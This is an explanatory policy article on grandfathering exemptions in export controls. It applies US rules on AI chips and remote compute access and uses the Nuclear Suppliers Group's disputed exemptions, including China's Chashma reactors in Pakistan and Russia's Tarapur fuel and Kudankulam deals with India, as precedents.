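# Grandfathering exemptions for installed systems and existing contracts in AI chip and compute export agreements

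## What is a grandfathering exemption in an export agreement?

A grandfathering exemption is a provision in a new rule that keeps contracts, equipment or activities from before a cut-off date under the earlier rules. Such exemptions are common in zoning and pension law. Governments also use them in export controls, which restrict the sale abroad of goods with military uses, because by the time several supplier countries agree to stop selling a product, their companies have usually signed contracts to sell more of it, and customers abroad already own some and need spare parts.

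The problem also arises with AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. As of late 2026, no multilateral agreement on AI chips with a grandfathering exemption appears to exist. There are precedents from other goods, especially nuclear reactors. For chips, there are national rules, mostly American, and some proposals. A clause that governments adopted for reactors can show how such bargains work, but it doesn't bind chip sellers.

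### One data centre, four questions

A real example is a notice of 31 May 2026 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces most US export controls on chips. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company's data centre is in a third country. But it did not require bona fide operators to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of such chips, "until further notice". A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia that otherwise obeyed the rules could therefore keep running its chips, but nobody could sell it more without a licence.

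In a hypothetical case, an operator signs a contract in January for 1,000 chips. On 1 July, when a new rule forbids further sales to it, 600 of the chips are running, 50 are in crates in its warehouse, 50 are at sea, and the manufacturer has not yet made the other 300. The operator also has a five-year maintenance contract with the supplier and rents half of its running chips to an AI company abroad. Four questions need separate answers: whether the operator may keep using the chips it has, whether the supplier may repair those that break, whether the rest of the order may be delivered, and whether the operator may keep renting out its chips.

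Continued use is the easiest exemption for the supplier's government to grant, because it would struggle to stop that use anyway when the chips are in another country and belong to someone else. (US law does claim authority over some goods after export, which is why continued use needed permission from BIS.) With repairs, the operator still depends on the supplier for parts, software updates and engineers who know the product. Repairs can also be hard to distinguish from upgrades, as when the supplier replaces a failed chip with a faster model.

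The 350 chips that have not arrived are exports of the kind the new rule is meant to stop, and they differ from chips ordered next year only in the date of the contract.

Renting is the hardest to fit in, because no chip crosses a border. The customer sends work over a network and gets results back, which lawyers call remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that BIS used to treat the sale of computing capacity as outside its rules, since the provider ships the user no goods, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips therefore appeared free to rent time on them elsewhere, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An agreement that dealt only with deliveries would not cover these rentals.

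### The kinds of exemption and their cut-off dates

Five kinds of exemption follow from these questions. Each protects something different and ties its cut-off date to a different event. Assuming the operator keeps the chips it already has, the choice of event determines how many it ends up with.

| Exemption for | The cut-off date attaches to | Result for the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed contracts | Signature | All 1,000 chips |
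| Shipments in transit | The position of the goods on the day | 700 chips |
| Installed equipment | Delivery, or installation | 650 chips if delivery counts, 600 if installation does |
| Servicing | Delivery or installation of the equipment that needs the work | Repairs for those 650 or 600 chips |
| Continuing services | Start of the service, or signature of the rental contract | The present tenant stays; new tenants come under the new rule |

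The nuclear guidelines contain an exemption for contracts and a narrow one for keeping existing plants safe. *INFCIRC/254/Rev.1/Part 1/Mod.3*, a circular in which the International Atomic Energy Agency published the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, exempts agreements and contracts made on or before 3 April 1992 from a stricter condition of supply. The word "agreements" is broad. Unlike a contract for two reactors, a general agreement between two governments to cooperate on nuclear energy may run for decades, and either government can later present a new contract as part of carrying it out. The same problem would arise with chips if the operator's January contract included an option on 5,000 more.

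A short provision, which US rules call a savings clause, usually covers shipments in transit. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* (2024) describes a typical one. It covered only goods moving under actual orders that, on 4 April 2024, were on the dock for loading, aboard a carrier or on their way to a port of export. A chip rule that BIS issued in November 2026 also requires shipments already under way to finish within 30 days, according to WilmerHale. In the invented case, only the 50 chips at sea would benefit.

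A government can also delay compliance for everyone, which is different from grandfathering. BIS (2025) made its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that it later abandoned, effective on 13 January 2025 but required compliance with most of it only from 15 May. During those four months companies could sign and deliver new deals as well as old ones, so a delay is a poor way to freeze the status quo.

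The November rule sets a deadline for services already running and grants them no lasting exemption. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives data centres that already supply significant computing power to companies based in China or the other listed countries 90 days to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already in place can also come under the rule if their owner later turns them over to such customers, so any exemption lasts only as long as the chip's use stays the same.

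A group of countries can also set the cut-off at the date each state joins. China, for example, had signed contracts for two reactors at Chashma in Pakistan before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 (Hibbs 2011, *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*). Under this kind of cut-off, a supplier still negotiating its entry can keep signing contracts that will be exempt once it joins.

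Some of these dates are easier to check than others. Outsiders can check delivery dates against customs records and transit dates against shipping papers. Installation happens inside the customer's building, so checking it requires either an inspection or the customer's word. A signature date is the weakest evidence because it appears on a private document that the parties can agree to backdate.

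These exemptions don't protect an operator whose earlier conduct was unlawful. The May notice made allowances only for operators who otherwise complied with US rules. By November, BIS was interpreting a 2023 rule as having always covered some rentals to Chinese companies, a position that National Law Review treats with open sarcasm. If a government can reinterpret the old rule, an exemption that preserves "the earlier rules" gives less protection than it appears to.

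### Why negotiators grant exemptions, and what they risk

The strongest motive for an exemption is probably to get a reluctant supplier to join. A supplier outside the group can take every order that the members turn down, so members may well prefer to admit it with two old contracts exempted rather than leave it outside with no limits. The exemption also lets the joining state honor its existing contracts.

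Exemptions for existing contracts also reflect a principle that trade lawyers call contract sanctity, which holds that a new export control should not stop the performance of a contract signed before it. The commercial argument for this principle is that buyers who expect a supplier's government to cancel orders will buy elsewhere or learn to make the product themselves. A seller whose government blocks a delivery may also face a claim from the buyer, and may then seek compensation from its own government. Whether either claim succeeds depends on the contract and on national law, and an exemption avoids both disputes.

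Another reason for an exemption is safety. The nuclear guidelines allow certain transfers, in exceptional cases, when an existing plant needs them to operate safely, provided that international safeguards (inspections and accounting of nuclear material) apply to the plant. This reason applies poorly to chips. A reactor without spare parts can endanger people who live nearby, while a rack of chips usually just stops computing, and the harm depends on what was running on it.

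However, these exemptions also give buyers an incentive to buy early. If governments announce in March that contracts signed before July will stand, buyers have four months to sign for everything they might want. Negotiators can reduce this incentive by setting the cut-off on or before the day of the announcement, or by capping the quantity exempted. Doubt about whether a rule is in force may have a similar effect. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. US officials disputed that there had been any gap. The example illustrates the incentive, but a single press report doesn't establish that any purchases took place.

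The other danger is that a supplier passes off a new deal as an old one. People present when China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 told Hibbs that Beijing listed what it still owed Pakistan and said it intended to sell no reactors beyond the first two at Chashma. By 2010 it was planning two more. Its officials gave vague assurances, which many in the room took to imply that the old trade agreement covered the new reactors. The meetings were closed, so the account of what China said in 2004 rests on participants' memories, which is a fair argument for attaching a published list of exempt contracts to any grandfathering clause.

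### How a supplier group works

A supplier group is a set of states that make a controlled good and agree on common conditions for exporting it, usually without a binding treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew out of talks after India's 1974 nuclear test, describes itself as a voluntary association. It has 48 participating governments and no formal secretariat. Its guidelines set conditions for supplying listed items, such as a promise from the importing government to use them for peaceful purposes.

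Participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on changes to its guidelines by consensus at a yearly plenary meeting, and each government then adopts the changes into its own law, according to VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from a research centre in Vienna. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government for a licence, and the group takes no collective decisions on applications. However, a government that refuses a licence for a dual-use item, meaning one with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, informs the others, and they consult it before they approve such a transfer themselves.

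The exporter's own government decides whether a contract is old enough to qualify for an exemption, and that government often wants the sale to go ahead. Other participants can object, but they cannot withdraw the licence. They cannot outvote that government either, because decisions are made by consensus and so need its agreement. Many states outside the group can export items of use to a nuclear weapons programme, which is a reason to admit them, but the European Leadership Network (2023) warned that each admission complicates consensus.

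Some members will take longer than others to change their laws, and in the meantime a company in the slowest country can still sign contracts that its own law permits. If the clause exempts "existing contracts" and leaves the cutoff date to national law, those contracts can be exempt too. Setting one calendar date for all members prevents this, at least on paper.

Members who doubt a claim can mostly only apply peer pressure, meaning questions, protests, publicity and bargaining without a formal penalty. For example, several governments, including the United States, asked China at the 2010 plenary to clarify its plans for Pakistan. A sanction is a formal penalty for a breach, such as a trade ban, a fine or the loss of membership rights. In the November 2026 chip rule, BIS wrote that it would consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control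 system for countries that tolerate evasion. The United States made that threat alone, under its own law. The threat is still only pressure, and it becomes a sanction when the import restriction takes effect.

### Who supplies AI chips

A supplier group for AI chips would have to bring together several industries. Toolmakers such as ASML in the Netherlands build the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. Firms such as Nvidia design chips with specialised software and mostly own no factories. Foundries, of which TSMC in Taiwan is the largest, manufacture the chips, and other firms package and test them. Cloud firms buy the finished chips in bulk, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a bill before Congress, asserts that the United States and its allies have an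 advantage in advanced chips and in the equipment and software needed to design them. That is a legislator's claim, but it suggests that the group's first members would come from these countries. Members would want different exemptions. A toolmaker with hundreds of machines in foreign factories cares most about servicing them, a chip designer about orders it has signed but not yet shipped, and a cloud firm about customers already using its chips.

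## How does the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempt earlier contracts and existing plants?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemptions are in paragraph 4 of its Part 1 Guidelines, which cover goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and their fuel. (Part 2 covers dual-use goods.) The newest version is the group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, also circulates the guidelines as INFCIRC/254. Its version can be out of date because the group posts changes on its website every year but forwards them to the agency only every third year. This lag doesn't affect the exemptions, because a revision the IAEA circulated in 2000 already had essentially the present wording. China therefore joined under the same clause in 2004.

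### Full-scope safeguards

Under paragraph 4(a), a supplier should send listed nuclear goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state has an agreement in force with the IAEA that applies safeguards to all the nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities. These are called full-scope safeguards, or comprehensive safeguards by the IAEA. Older, item-specific safeguards cover only the plant or fuel that a foreign supplier delivered, so a country that has only these can keep inspectors out of a reactor it built itself.

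The condition affects India and Pakistan most. Both have nuclear weapons, but neither is among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so suppliers must treat them as non-nuclear-weapon states. Neither accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. Under paragraph 4(a) alone, no member of the group could sell either country a reactor without departing from the guidelines.

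Before 1992, most members could sell to countries without full-scope safeguards. According to McGoldrick's article for the Arms Control Association, *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, Canada and the United States already insisted on these safeguards. Most other suppliers did not, and they won lucrative contracts from Argentina and Brazil as a result. Then IAEA inspectors discovered how much Iraq had bought from Western firms for its weapons programme, and the group adopted the full-scope condition at its plenary in Warsaw. The cut-off date, 3 April 1992, was the last day of that plenary, so companies had no time to sign new deals between the decision and the deadline, although they may have seen the decision coming.

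### Supplies for the safety of an existing plant

In exceptional cases, paragraph 4(b) allows a supplier to transfer goods to a plant in a country without full-scope safeguards if the goods are "deemed essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and the plant itself is under safeguards. The supplier should tell the other members whether it intends to approve or refuse the transfer, and consult them if appropriate.

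The text doesn't say who decides whether a transfer is essential for safety, so in practice the supplier does. It also doesn't say by what date a plant must exist to count as "existing". If a plant counts from the day it starts up, then any reactor a supplier builds in India or Pakistan qualifies for safety supplies afterwards, even if the supplier built it under a doubtful claim. If the word means existing in April 1992, newer plants would have to run without foreign safety parts. Governments would probably choose the more generous reading, since nobody wants plants to run without those parts.

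It is also unclear which goods qualify. A replacement part for a cooling system clearly affects safety. Fuel is a harder case because a reactor that runs out of it can simply shut down. When Russia invoked the exception in 2001 to supply fuel to India's Tarapur reactors, the United States and others regarded the export as a violation.

Members support suspending nuclear transfers to a country that violates its safeguards obligations, but paragraph 17(f) exempts transfers made under the safety exception. The drafters apparently did not want to punish a government by leaving its reactors unsafe.

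### Agreements from before the cut-off date

The grandfathering exemption is in paragraph 4(c). The original participants may set aside the full-scope condition for "agreements or contracts" dated 3 April 1992 or earlier. For countries that adhere later, the condition applies only to "agreements" drawn up after their date of adherence, with no mention of contracts.

The exemption lifts only one condition. An exempt buyer must still promise not to make explosives with the goods, protect them against theft and accept limits on transferring them to others. Under paragraph 10, the supplier must still be satisfied that the transfer would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, and that test overrides everything else in the guidelines. Paragraph 4(d) also requires item-specific safeguards on exempt transfers, which must meet an IAEA standard for duration and coverage. A grandfathered reactor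 is therefore subject to inspection even if the buyer's other reactors are not.

The exemption also removes the duty to inform other members about transfers under old agreements, which the drafters may not have intended. That duty is in paragraph 4(b), and paragraph 4(c) exempts old agreements from both 4(a) and 4(b). A supplier that sends a whole reactor under an old agreement therefore has only a general duty, in paragraph 17, to stay in contact and consult, even though a supplier that sends a safety part is supposed to tell the group.

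"Date of adherence" is also imprecise. China joined the group in 2004, but in the list of revisions attached to the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), it first appears among the governments behind Part 1 in a revision whose diplomatic notes date from December 2005. The gap made no difference to the reactors in Pakistan. An uncertainty of a year or more would matter a great deal for chips, because a buyer can order thousands of them in an afternoon.

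### Framework agreements, extra reactors and the missing end date

The largest gap in the text is that it does not specify whether an old framework agreement (a general agreement between two governments to cooperate) exempts a contract that companies sign after the cut-off.

The wording partly supports a supplier who says yes. Paragraph 4(c) lists agreements and contracts separately, which suggests that an agreement can qualify without a contract. Paragraph 4(d) refers to transfers "under agreements", under which suppliers should introduce the full-scope condition as early as possible. That instruction makes more sense for an arrangement that runs for decades than for a single order with a fixed delivery date.

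The group's stated purpose supports a narrower reading of the clause. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which reproduces the group's own history, quotes the Warsaw declaration in which members sought full-scope safeguards as a condition for "all significant, new nuclear exports" to non-nuclear-weapon states. A reactor that a buyer orders in 1998 is a new export in any ordinary sense, whatever treaty covers the order. McGoldrick likewise reads the clause as covering only supply commitments that already existed. This narrow reading is the better one, because a framework agreement without an expiry date would otherwise exempt all future trade between two countries. Still, the drafters could easily have excluded framework agreements explicitly but didn't, which weakens the case for this reading.

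The cut-off exemption covers earlier agreements and contracts, and the words "existing facilities" appear only in the safety exception. A third reactor is therefore not exempt just because it stands beside two exempt ones. It needs its own earlier agreement or contract. A supplier can get around this only by arguing that the old agreement covered the whole site or that the old contract included an option on another unit. The guidelines have no rule for options.

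The exemption has no end date. Suppliers "undertake to strive" for full-scope safeguards under old agreements, but paragraph 4(d) sets no deadline and no consequence for failing. The other members can't easily tighten the wording, because paragraph 18 requires unanimous consent for any change, so a supplier that benefits from the vague clause can block an amendment.

### The 2006 evidence requirement

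The members may have closed part of this gap in 2006. According to Vishwanathan's commentary on the group's 2012 plenary, *‘Chinese Checkers’ At The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, they agreed by consensus that a member wanting to grandfather specific exports in future would have to produce documentary evidence, such as commercial contracts with agencies in the buyer's country.

This rule would be important, but the public evidence for it is thin. The 2023 guidelines do not contain it. The group's own history, as the IAEA circulated it in 2026, describes decisions from the 2004 and 2005 plenaries and then turns to India without mentioning the rule. That omission is weak evidence against the rule, because the group keeps its meetings confidential and can agree on how to apply a clause without amending it. Vishwanathan, who taught at a research institute in Bangalore, was also arguing against China's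 position when he cited the rule. His account is specific enough to take seriously, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on it without a document from the group.

If the rule is as Vishwanathan describes it, it answers most of the question about framework agreements, because a general treaty of cooperation is not evidence of a specific export in the way that a signed order for a named reactor is. China was already a member in 2006, so it must have gone along with the consensus. The rule applied to future claims, so it would not have reopened earlier ones. The words "such as" also leave room for other documents, perhaps a letter of intent or the minutes of a meeting between ministers, and Vishwanathan mentions no one responsible for examining them.

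### Chashma-2

China's second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan is the simpler of the two early claims. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a 1993 procedure requires new members to accept the guidelines in full. China therefore had to fit its trade with Pakistan under paragraph 4(c), and when it joined in 2004 it gave the group a formal "declaration of existing projects".

According to McGoldrick, the declaration cited a 1991 cooperation agreement with Pakistan. Under that agreement, China had supplied a 300-megawatt reactor at Chashma and had just committed to supply another of 325 megawatts. China argued that neither was a new commitment. McGoldrick calls this dubious because the 1991 agreement was a general framework and reportedly contained no promise to supply reactors at Chashma.

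His objection works against the framework agreement, but China had a stronger case based on its contracts for both reactors, which Hibbs reported it had signed before it joined. A contract is an agreement in the everyday sense, and the Chashma-2 contract was for a particular reactor. Chashma-2 falls outside the exemption only if "agreements", in the sentence about later adherents, means agreements between governments and the agreement must itself promise the goods. Few governments would read the clause so strictly against a state they had just persuaded to join. Because the cut-off depends on when a state joins, China was able to take on the second reactor shortly before its own deadline.

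Vishwanathan gives the fullest account of what China claimed, and the list was longer than two reactors:

- lifetime support and fuel for Chashma-1 and Chashma-2
- heavy water and operational safety services for the nuclear power plant at Karachi
- fuel and operational safety services for two research reactors at PINSTECH, a Pakistani research institute

All of these plants were under item-specific safeguards. Some of the safety services might have qualified under paragraph 4(b) anyway, but China would then have had to inform the group about each transfer. China avoided this by listing the services as old commitments.

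The list is more useful than the clause it relied on. It includes the name of each plant and what China would do there, so another member could check a later shipment against it. It also sets a generous time limit, because "lifetime" support lasts until the reactors close.

The United States treated the list as valid. Condoleezza Rice, then Secretary of State, repeated its contents publicly in April 2006, according to Vishwanathan. A State Department spokesman later told The Washington Times (2010) that the United States was worried about new reactors "beyond cooperation that was 'grandfathered'" when China joined, which implies that it accepted the earlier ones. The group has no procedure for approving such a declaration, and it accepted this one by admitting China after the declaration had been presented.

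Sources disagree on the date of the framework agreement. McGoldrick and Vishwanathan date it to 1991, while Patil (2015), in *How far is China's nuclear commerce with Pakistan in violation*, gives 15 September 1986 and adds that it runs indefinitely. They may mean two different documents. Both dates fall well before 2004, so the difference does not affect Chashma-2, but an agreement with no end date would suit a supplier that hoped to add more reactors later, as China did.

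### Kudankulam

Russia's claim was weaker on the facts, although it also relied on an agreement that predated the rule. In the late 1990s, Russia was preparing to supply two large reactors for Kudankulam, at the southern tip of India. India did not have full-scope safeguards, but Russia said that a 1988 agreement between the Soviet Union and India exempted the sale.

The 1988 agreement was old enough under either possible cut-off date. Russia had belonged to the group since its first meetings, so its cut-off was presumably April 1992. One could also argue for April 1993, because the IAEA lists a separate Russian communication on the revised guidelines from that month.

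The dispute was over what the 1988 agreement contained, which McGoldrick describes as a general legal framework with no commitments to supply anything. If he is right, Russia needed the broad reading of paragraph 4(c), in which a framework agreement exempts contracts that companies sign years after the cut-off. If the agreement committed Moscow to particular reactors, the later contracts would only have set the price and schedule, and Russia's position would be much closer to China's over Chashma-2. McGoldrick was a critic of the sale, so his description is not neutral, but his distinction between a general framework and a commitment to supply is the right test.

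There is also a practical argument against the Russian claim. A framework agreement without orders creates few of the commitments that grandfathering protects, such as parts already in production or a utility's plans that rely on the power. By the late 1990s, Russia had also had several years to make new sales to India conditional on full-scope safeguards, as paragraph 4(d) asked it to strive to do.

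McGoldrick writes that the United States and other members questioned the exports "to no avail". He names no member that endorsed Russia's reading, but Russia didn't need an endorsement because its own government issued the licences. If the 2006 evidence requirement had applied at the time, Russia would have had to show an earlier contract or something equally specific.

### The 2008 waiver for India

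India later received a waiver, which is a different kind of exemption. A government that seeks a waiver concedes that the rule applies and needs the other members' consensus to lift it, whereas it can make a grandfather claim on its own authority.

The group took about three years over India's. It began to examine the matter in 2005, after a joint statement by the United States and India, and adopted a policy statement in September 2008. According to the group's own history, the members took note of several Indian commitments before they agreed:

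- to separate civil nuclear plants from military ones and place the civil plants under IAEA safeguards
- to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access
- to continue a moratorium on nuclear tests
- to strengthen its export controls and follow the group's guidelines

In return, members may sell listed nuclear goods to India for peaceful use in its safeguarded civil plants if each sale meets the rest of the guidelines. Members report the transfers they approve, and the group's chair consults India and reports to the plenary. Paragraph 4(c) does not require comparable reporting on grandfathered sales.

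The waiver was also much broader than the exemption Russia had claimed. It lists no reactors and sets no cut-off date, so it covers deals that nobody had thought of in 2008. A defender of grandfathering could fairly say that two reactors at Kudankulam weakened the full-scope condition less than a permanent exemption for a whole country. McGoldrick, who disliked both, thought the waiver was neither the first assault on the condition nor the most egregious. That ranking makes sense if the main concern is whether members follow an agreed procedure, but less sense if it is how many reactors end up in countries without full-scope safeguards.

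Consensus on India also required China's consent. Hibbs writes that Beijing went along with the American request but told the group it favoured the waiver on the principle of "non-discrimination", which would suit a later request for Pakistan. When China planned further reactors there, Washington urged it to seek its own waiver, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Suppliers in New Zealand* (2010). But some members were ready to accept a grandfather claim instead, because it would spare them pressure from Beijing and a long debate about the guidelines.

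## How did members respond when Russia and China claimed disputed exemptions?

### Fuel for Tarapur, 2001

The Tarapur power station in western India has two small American-built reactors. They run on low-enriched uranium, and India could not make enough of it, so the station depended on foreign fuel. The United States stopped supplying the fuel in 1980. France took over until it also began to require full-scope safeguards, and China then replaced France, according to Squassoni's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* (2006), a report for the US Congress. China, which had not yet joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, stopped after India tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

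Russia supplied 58 tonnes of fuel to India's Tarapur nuclear power station under a deal it made in 2000. It could not plausibly present such a recent deal as an old contract, so it relied on the safety exception. *Multilateral export controls* (Anthony 2002), a chapter in the yearbook of a Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Russia argued the reactors would become unsafe if they kept burning their existing fuel. Russia also argued that refusing to supply Tarapur would do little for non-proliferation, because India had already shown that it could build weapons without the station.

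The members had already dealt with most of this argument. According to Anthony, they agreed in 1994 that the safety exception covered only transfers essential to prevent or correct a radiological hazard. The hazard had to pose a significant danger to public health, with no other realistic way to address it. India could have addressed this hazard by shutting the reactors down. Wagner reported in *Russia, India Sign Secret Nuclear Energy Accord* (2000) that a State Department official said the deal "does not come close" to the safety test.

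Nearly every other member rejected the Russian claim. In a State Department statement, *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India*, Reeker (2001) said that the "overwhelming majority" of members had expressed strong concerns at a meeting in December 2000. Anthony, writing about a year later, reported that every participating state except Belarus, which had joined only in 2000, rejected Russia's arguments at successive meetings. The group had 39 members, so there were 37 objectors if all of them took a position. The Arms Control Association's later fact sheet, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, gives the count as 32 of 34. The two figures agree if 34 governments, including Russia and Belarus, were at the meeting in question, but that is a guess.

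The objectors used most diplomatic tools short of a penalty. France, which held the chair, called a special plenary meeting in Vienna for November 2000, according to the U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2000). Members also sent diplomatic protests to Moscow, according to a trade newsletter cited in Disarmament Diplomacy's *India Tests Ballistic Missile, Receives Uranium from Russia* (2001), and the United States publicly called on Russia to cancel the supply. Some governments apparently went further, and Anthony reports that they warned that the group depended on solidarity and that if one state could do this kind of business, others might have to review their own policies. None seems to have acted on that warning over Tarapur.

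Russia delivered the fuel anyway. Zee News, an Indian outlet, reported that it arrived in two lots in January and February 2001 and put the price at 1.175 billion rupees, then about $25 million. That November, again over American objections, Russia signed the contract for the two reactors at Kudankulam, reportedly worth $2.6 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, India Conclude Nuclear Reactor Deal*.

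But the protests may have had a delayed effect. Squassoni writes that Russia halted fuel supplies to Tarapur in December 2004 at the group's insistence. This is some of the best evidence in any of these cases that peer pressure changed a supplier's behavior, but it is weaker than it first appears. Indian sources told Zee News that the 2001 fuel would last five or six years. If so, India didn't need more until about 2006, and Russia gave up very little by stopping in 2004. That account is hard to reconcile with Squassoni's description of Russia supplying fuel from 2001 to 2004, which suggests further deliveries in between. She also cites a May 2005 press report that Russia was already reviewing its decision.

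### The second Tarapur shipment, 2006

In March 2006 Russia agreed to send about 60 tonnes more fuel to Tarapur. It notified the group and again invoked the safety exception, according to the Indian foreign ministry's answers to reporters (Indian Embassy in Washington, 2006). A spokesman for Russia's atomic energy agency told the Financial Times that Tarapur was running on fuel it had burned beyond the planned level, and that the delivery complied with the guidelines. The Indian magazine Frontline reported that a spokesman for the same agency conceded that the supply violated the guidelines but defended it on safety grounds. Frontline only paraphrased the concession, so its report may overstate what he said.

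Diplomats told the Financial Times that members were generally unhappy (Dinmore and Buckley, *Concern over Russian plan to sell nuclear reactor fuel*, 2006). One senior diplomat dismissed the safety argument but added that "these are guidelines not rules". The American response was much milder than in 2001, when Washington had objected to the sale itself, and this time focused mainly on the timing. A State Department spokesman recognised that India needed fuel but said such deals should wait until India had taken steps it had promised, according to Rediff's *US objects to Russian fuel for Tarapur* (2006).

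The reason was that the United States also wanted to trade with India. In July 2005 President Bush had promised to work with other governments towards full civil nuclear trade with India, including "expeditious consideration of fuel supplies" for Tarapur. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, told the Financial Times that the administration had thereby given up much of its authority to object when others broke the group's rules. He also predicted that China would ask to resume its nuclear trade with Pakistan.

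Washington asked Russia to hold the fuel back until the group had formally changed its rules, but Russia delivered it within weeks. American officials then asked India to leave the fuel in storage, and one of them described the transfer as an "irritant" that had not been a major issue, according to an April 2006 Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The group granted India a waiver in 2008, so Russia no longer needed the safety exception. Russia then agreed to a renewable five-year contract to supply Tarapur, the Arms Control Association reported.

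### Chashma-3 and Chashma-4

Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 are power reactors of about 315 megawatts each, close in size to the two China had already supplied to the same site in Pakistan. Until March 2010, outsiders had only rumours and unconfirmed claims from Islamabad about the deal. That month, at a trade exhibition in Beijing, Hibbs saw both units listed on a display panel among the projects of a subsidiary of China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the state company that exports reactors. CNNC also posted a statement about the deal on its website and removed it once people began asking questions, according to The Washington Times. The exemption for old agreements does not specifically require members to report a transfer, so other members may learn of one only after the companies have signed.

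At the plenary in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 2010, ten member governments asked China to explain the reactor sale. China replied in a prepared statement that its current and future nuclear trade would comply with its commitments, without naming an exemption. The State Department thought the reactors seemed to go beyond the 2004 exemption and wanted China to seek a waiver like India's.

Ten of the 46 governments asked for an explanation, a much weaker response than the near-unanimous rejection over Tarapur. More governments may have been uneasy, since one that agreed with the ten had no need to repeat the question. Even so, Hibbs wrote that the other 45 members had no common response to China's plans.

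The exchange was more direct at the next plenary, in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, in June 2011. The United States and European governments expressed concern and asked for more information, according to diplomats cited in Dawn. One of the diplomats said China replied that both reactors came under the agreement grandfathered when it joined the group, and that it felt no need to go further. The group's public statement on the meeting did not mention Chashma.

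By then Pakistani officials had told Hibbs that they were starting work on the foundations of Chashma-3. The same diplomat suggested settling for a promise from China that Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 would be the last reactors it built without asking the group. On those terms, the diplomat thought, accepting the two reactors might be "a price worth paying". But China had reportedly said the same about Chashma-2 in 2004. Hibbs and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment proposed criteria that any country without full-scope safeguards could meet in return for nuclear trade. Hibbs admitted that the idea would meet fierce opposition, but he thought that otherwise China and Pakistan would go ahead with no conditions.

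China and Pakistan went ahead with both reactors. Chashma-3 began supplying the grid in October 2016 and Chashma-4 in June 2017, according to *Nuclear Reactors in Pakistan*, a data page from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body.

### Karachi and Chashma-5

China then supplied Karachi with two much larger reactors of a newer design, the Hualong One. The first joined the grid in 2021 and the second in 2022, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan*. They are harder to justify under an old agreement than any of the Chashma reactors, because the only items at Karachi on China's 2004 list, as Vishwanathan gives it, were supplies and services for the small Canadian-built reactor already there. It is unclear which exemption China claimed for the new reactors, or who challenged it inside the group. The group's meetings are closed, so members may have objected even though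 China finished the reactors.

Chashma-5, another Hualong One, is the newest case. CNNC and Pakistan's atomic energy commission signed a cooperation agreement for it in November 2017 and a $4.8 billion deal in June 2023 (World Nuclear News, *Agreement reached for Chashma unit 5*). Pakistan's government approved the project that July at a lower cost of 1,048 billion rupees ($3.7 billion), of which Chinese credit would cover 821 billion, or 78% (World Nuclear News, *Pakistan formalises Chashma 5 approval*). The Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority licensed construction on 26 December 2024 (*PNRA Issued Construction License to Chashma Nuclear Power Plant Unit 5*, 2024), and builders poured the first concrete around the turn of the year. The World Nuclear Association still listed the reactor as under construction on 1 October 2026.

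If China regards Chashma-5 as grandfathered, it is relying on a general agreement from before 2004 to cover a reactor ordered at least 13 years later. If Vishwanathan describes the 2006 evidence requirement correctly, it should have ruled that out, because no commercial contract from before 2004 could have named this reactor.

Pakistan's six working reactors have a combined capacity of 3,262 megawatts. Chashma-1 and Chashma-2, the two that the United States accepted as exempt, provide 600 megawatts of that. The other four provide more than 80% of the country's nuclear capacity, and China supplied them after the exemption had run out under the American interpretation.

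| Export | Exemption claimed | Response of other members | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tarapur fuel, 2001 | Safety | All but Belarus rejected the claim; special meeting, protests in Moscow | 58 tonnes delivered; Russia halted supply in December 2004 |
| Tarapur fuel, 2006 | Safety | General discontent; US request for delay | Delivered by late April 2006 |
| Chashma-3 and -4 | Agreement from before 2004 | Ten members asked for an explanation in 2010; US and European requests in 2011 | On the grid in 2016 and 2017 |
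| Karachi-2 and -3 | Unclear | Unclear | On the grid in 2021 and 2022 |
| Chashma-5 | Unclear | Unclear | Under construction in October 2026 |

### Why no sanction followed

The guidelines are voluntary and contain no penalty for a supplier that misuses an exemption. Hibbs said in 2010 that the United States could do nothing to prevent China from going ahead.

The consensus rule also let the accused supplier block a penalty or a tighter exemption. In June 2000, two months before Russia agreed to supply the fuel, the group was trying to clarify and strengthen the part of the guidelines that contains the exemptions. According to the U.S. State Department's fact sheet, the group made little progress, "primarily because of Russian opposition".

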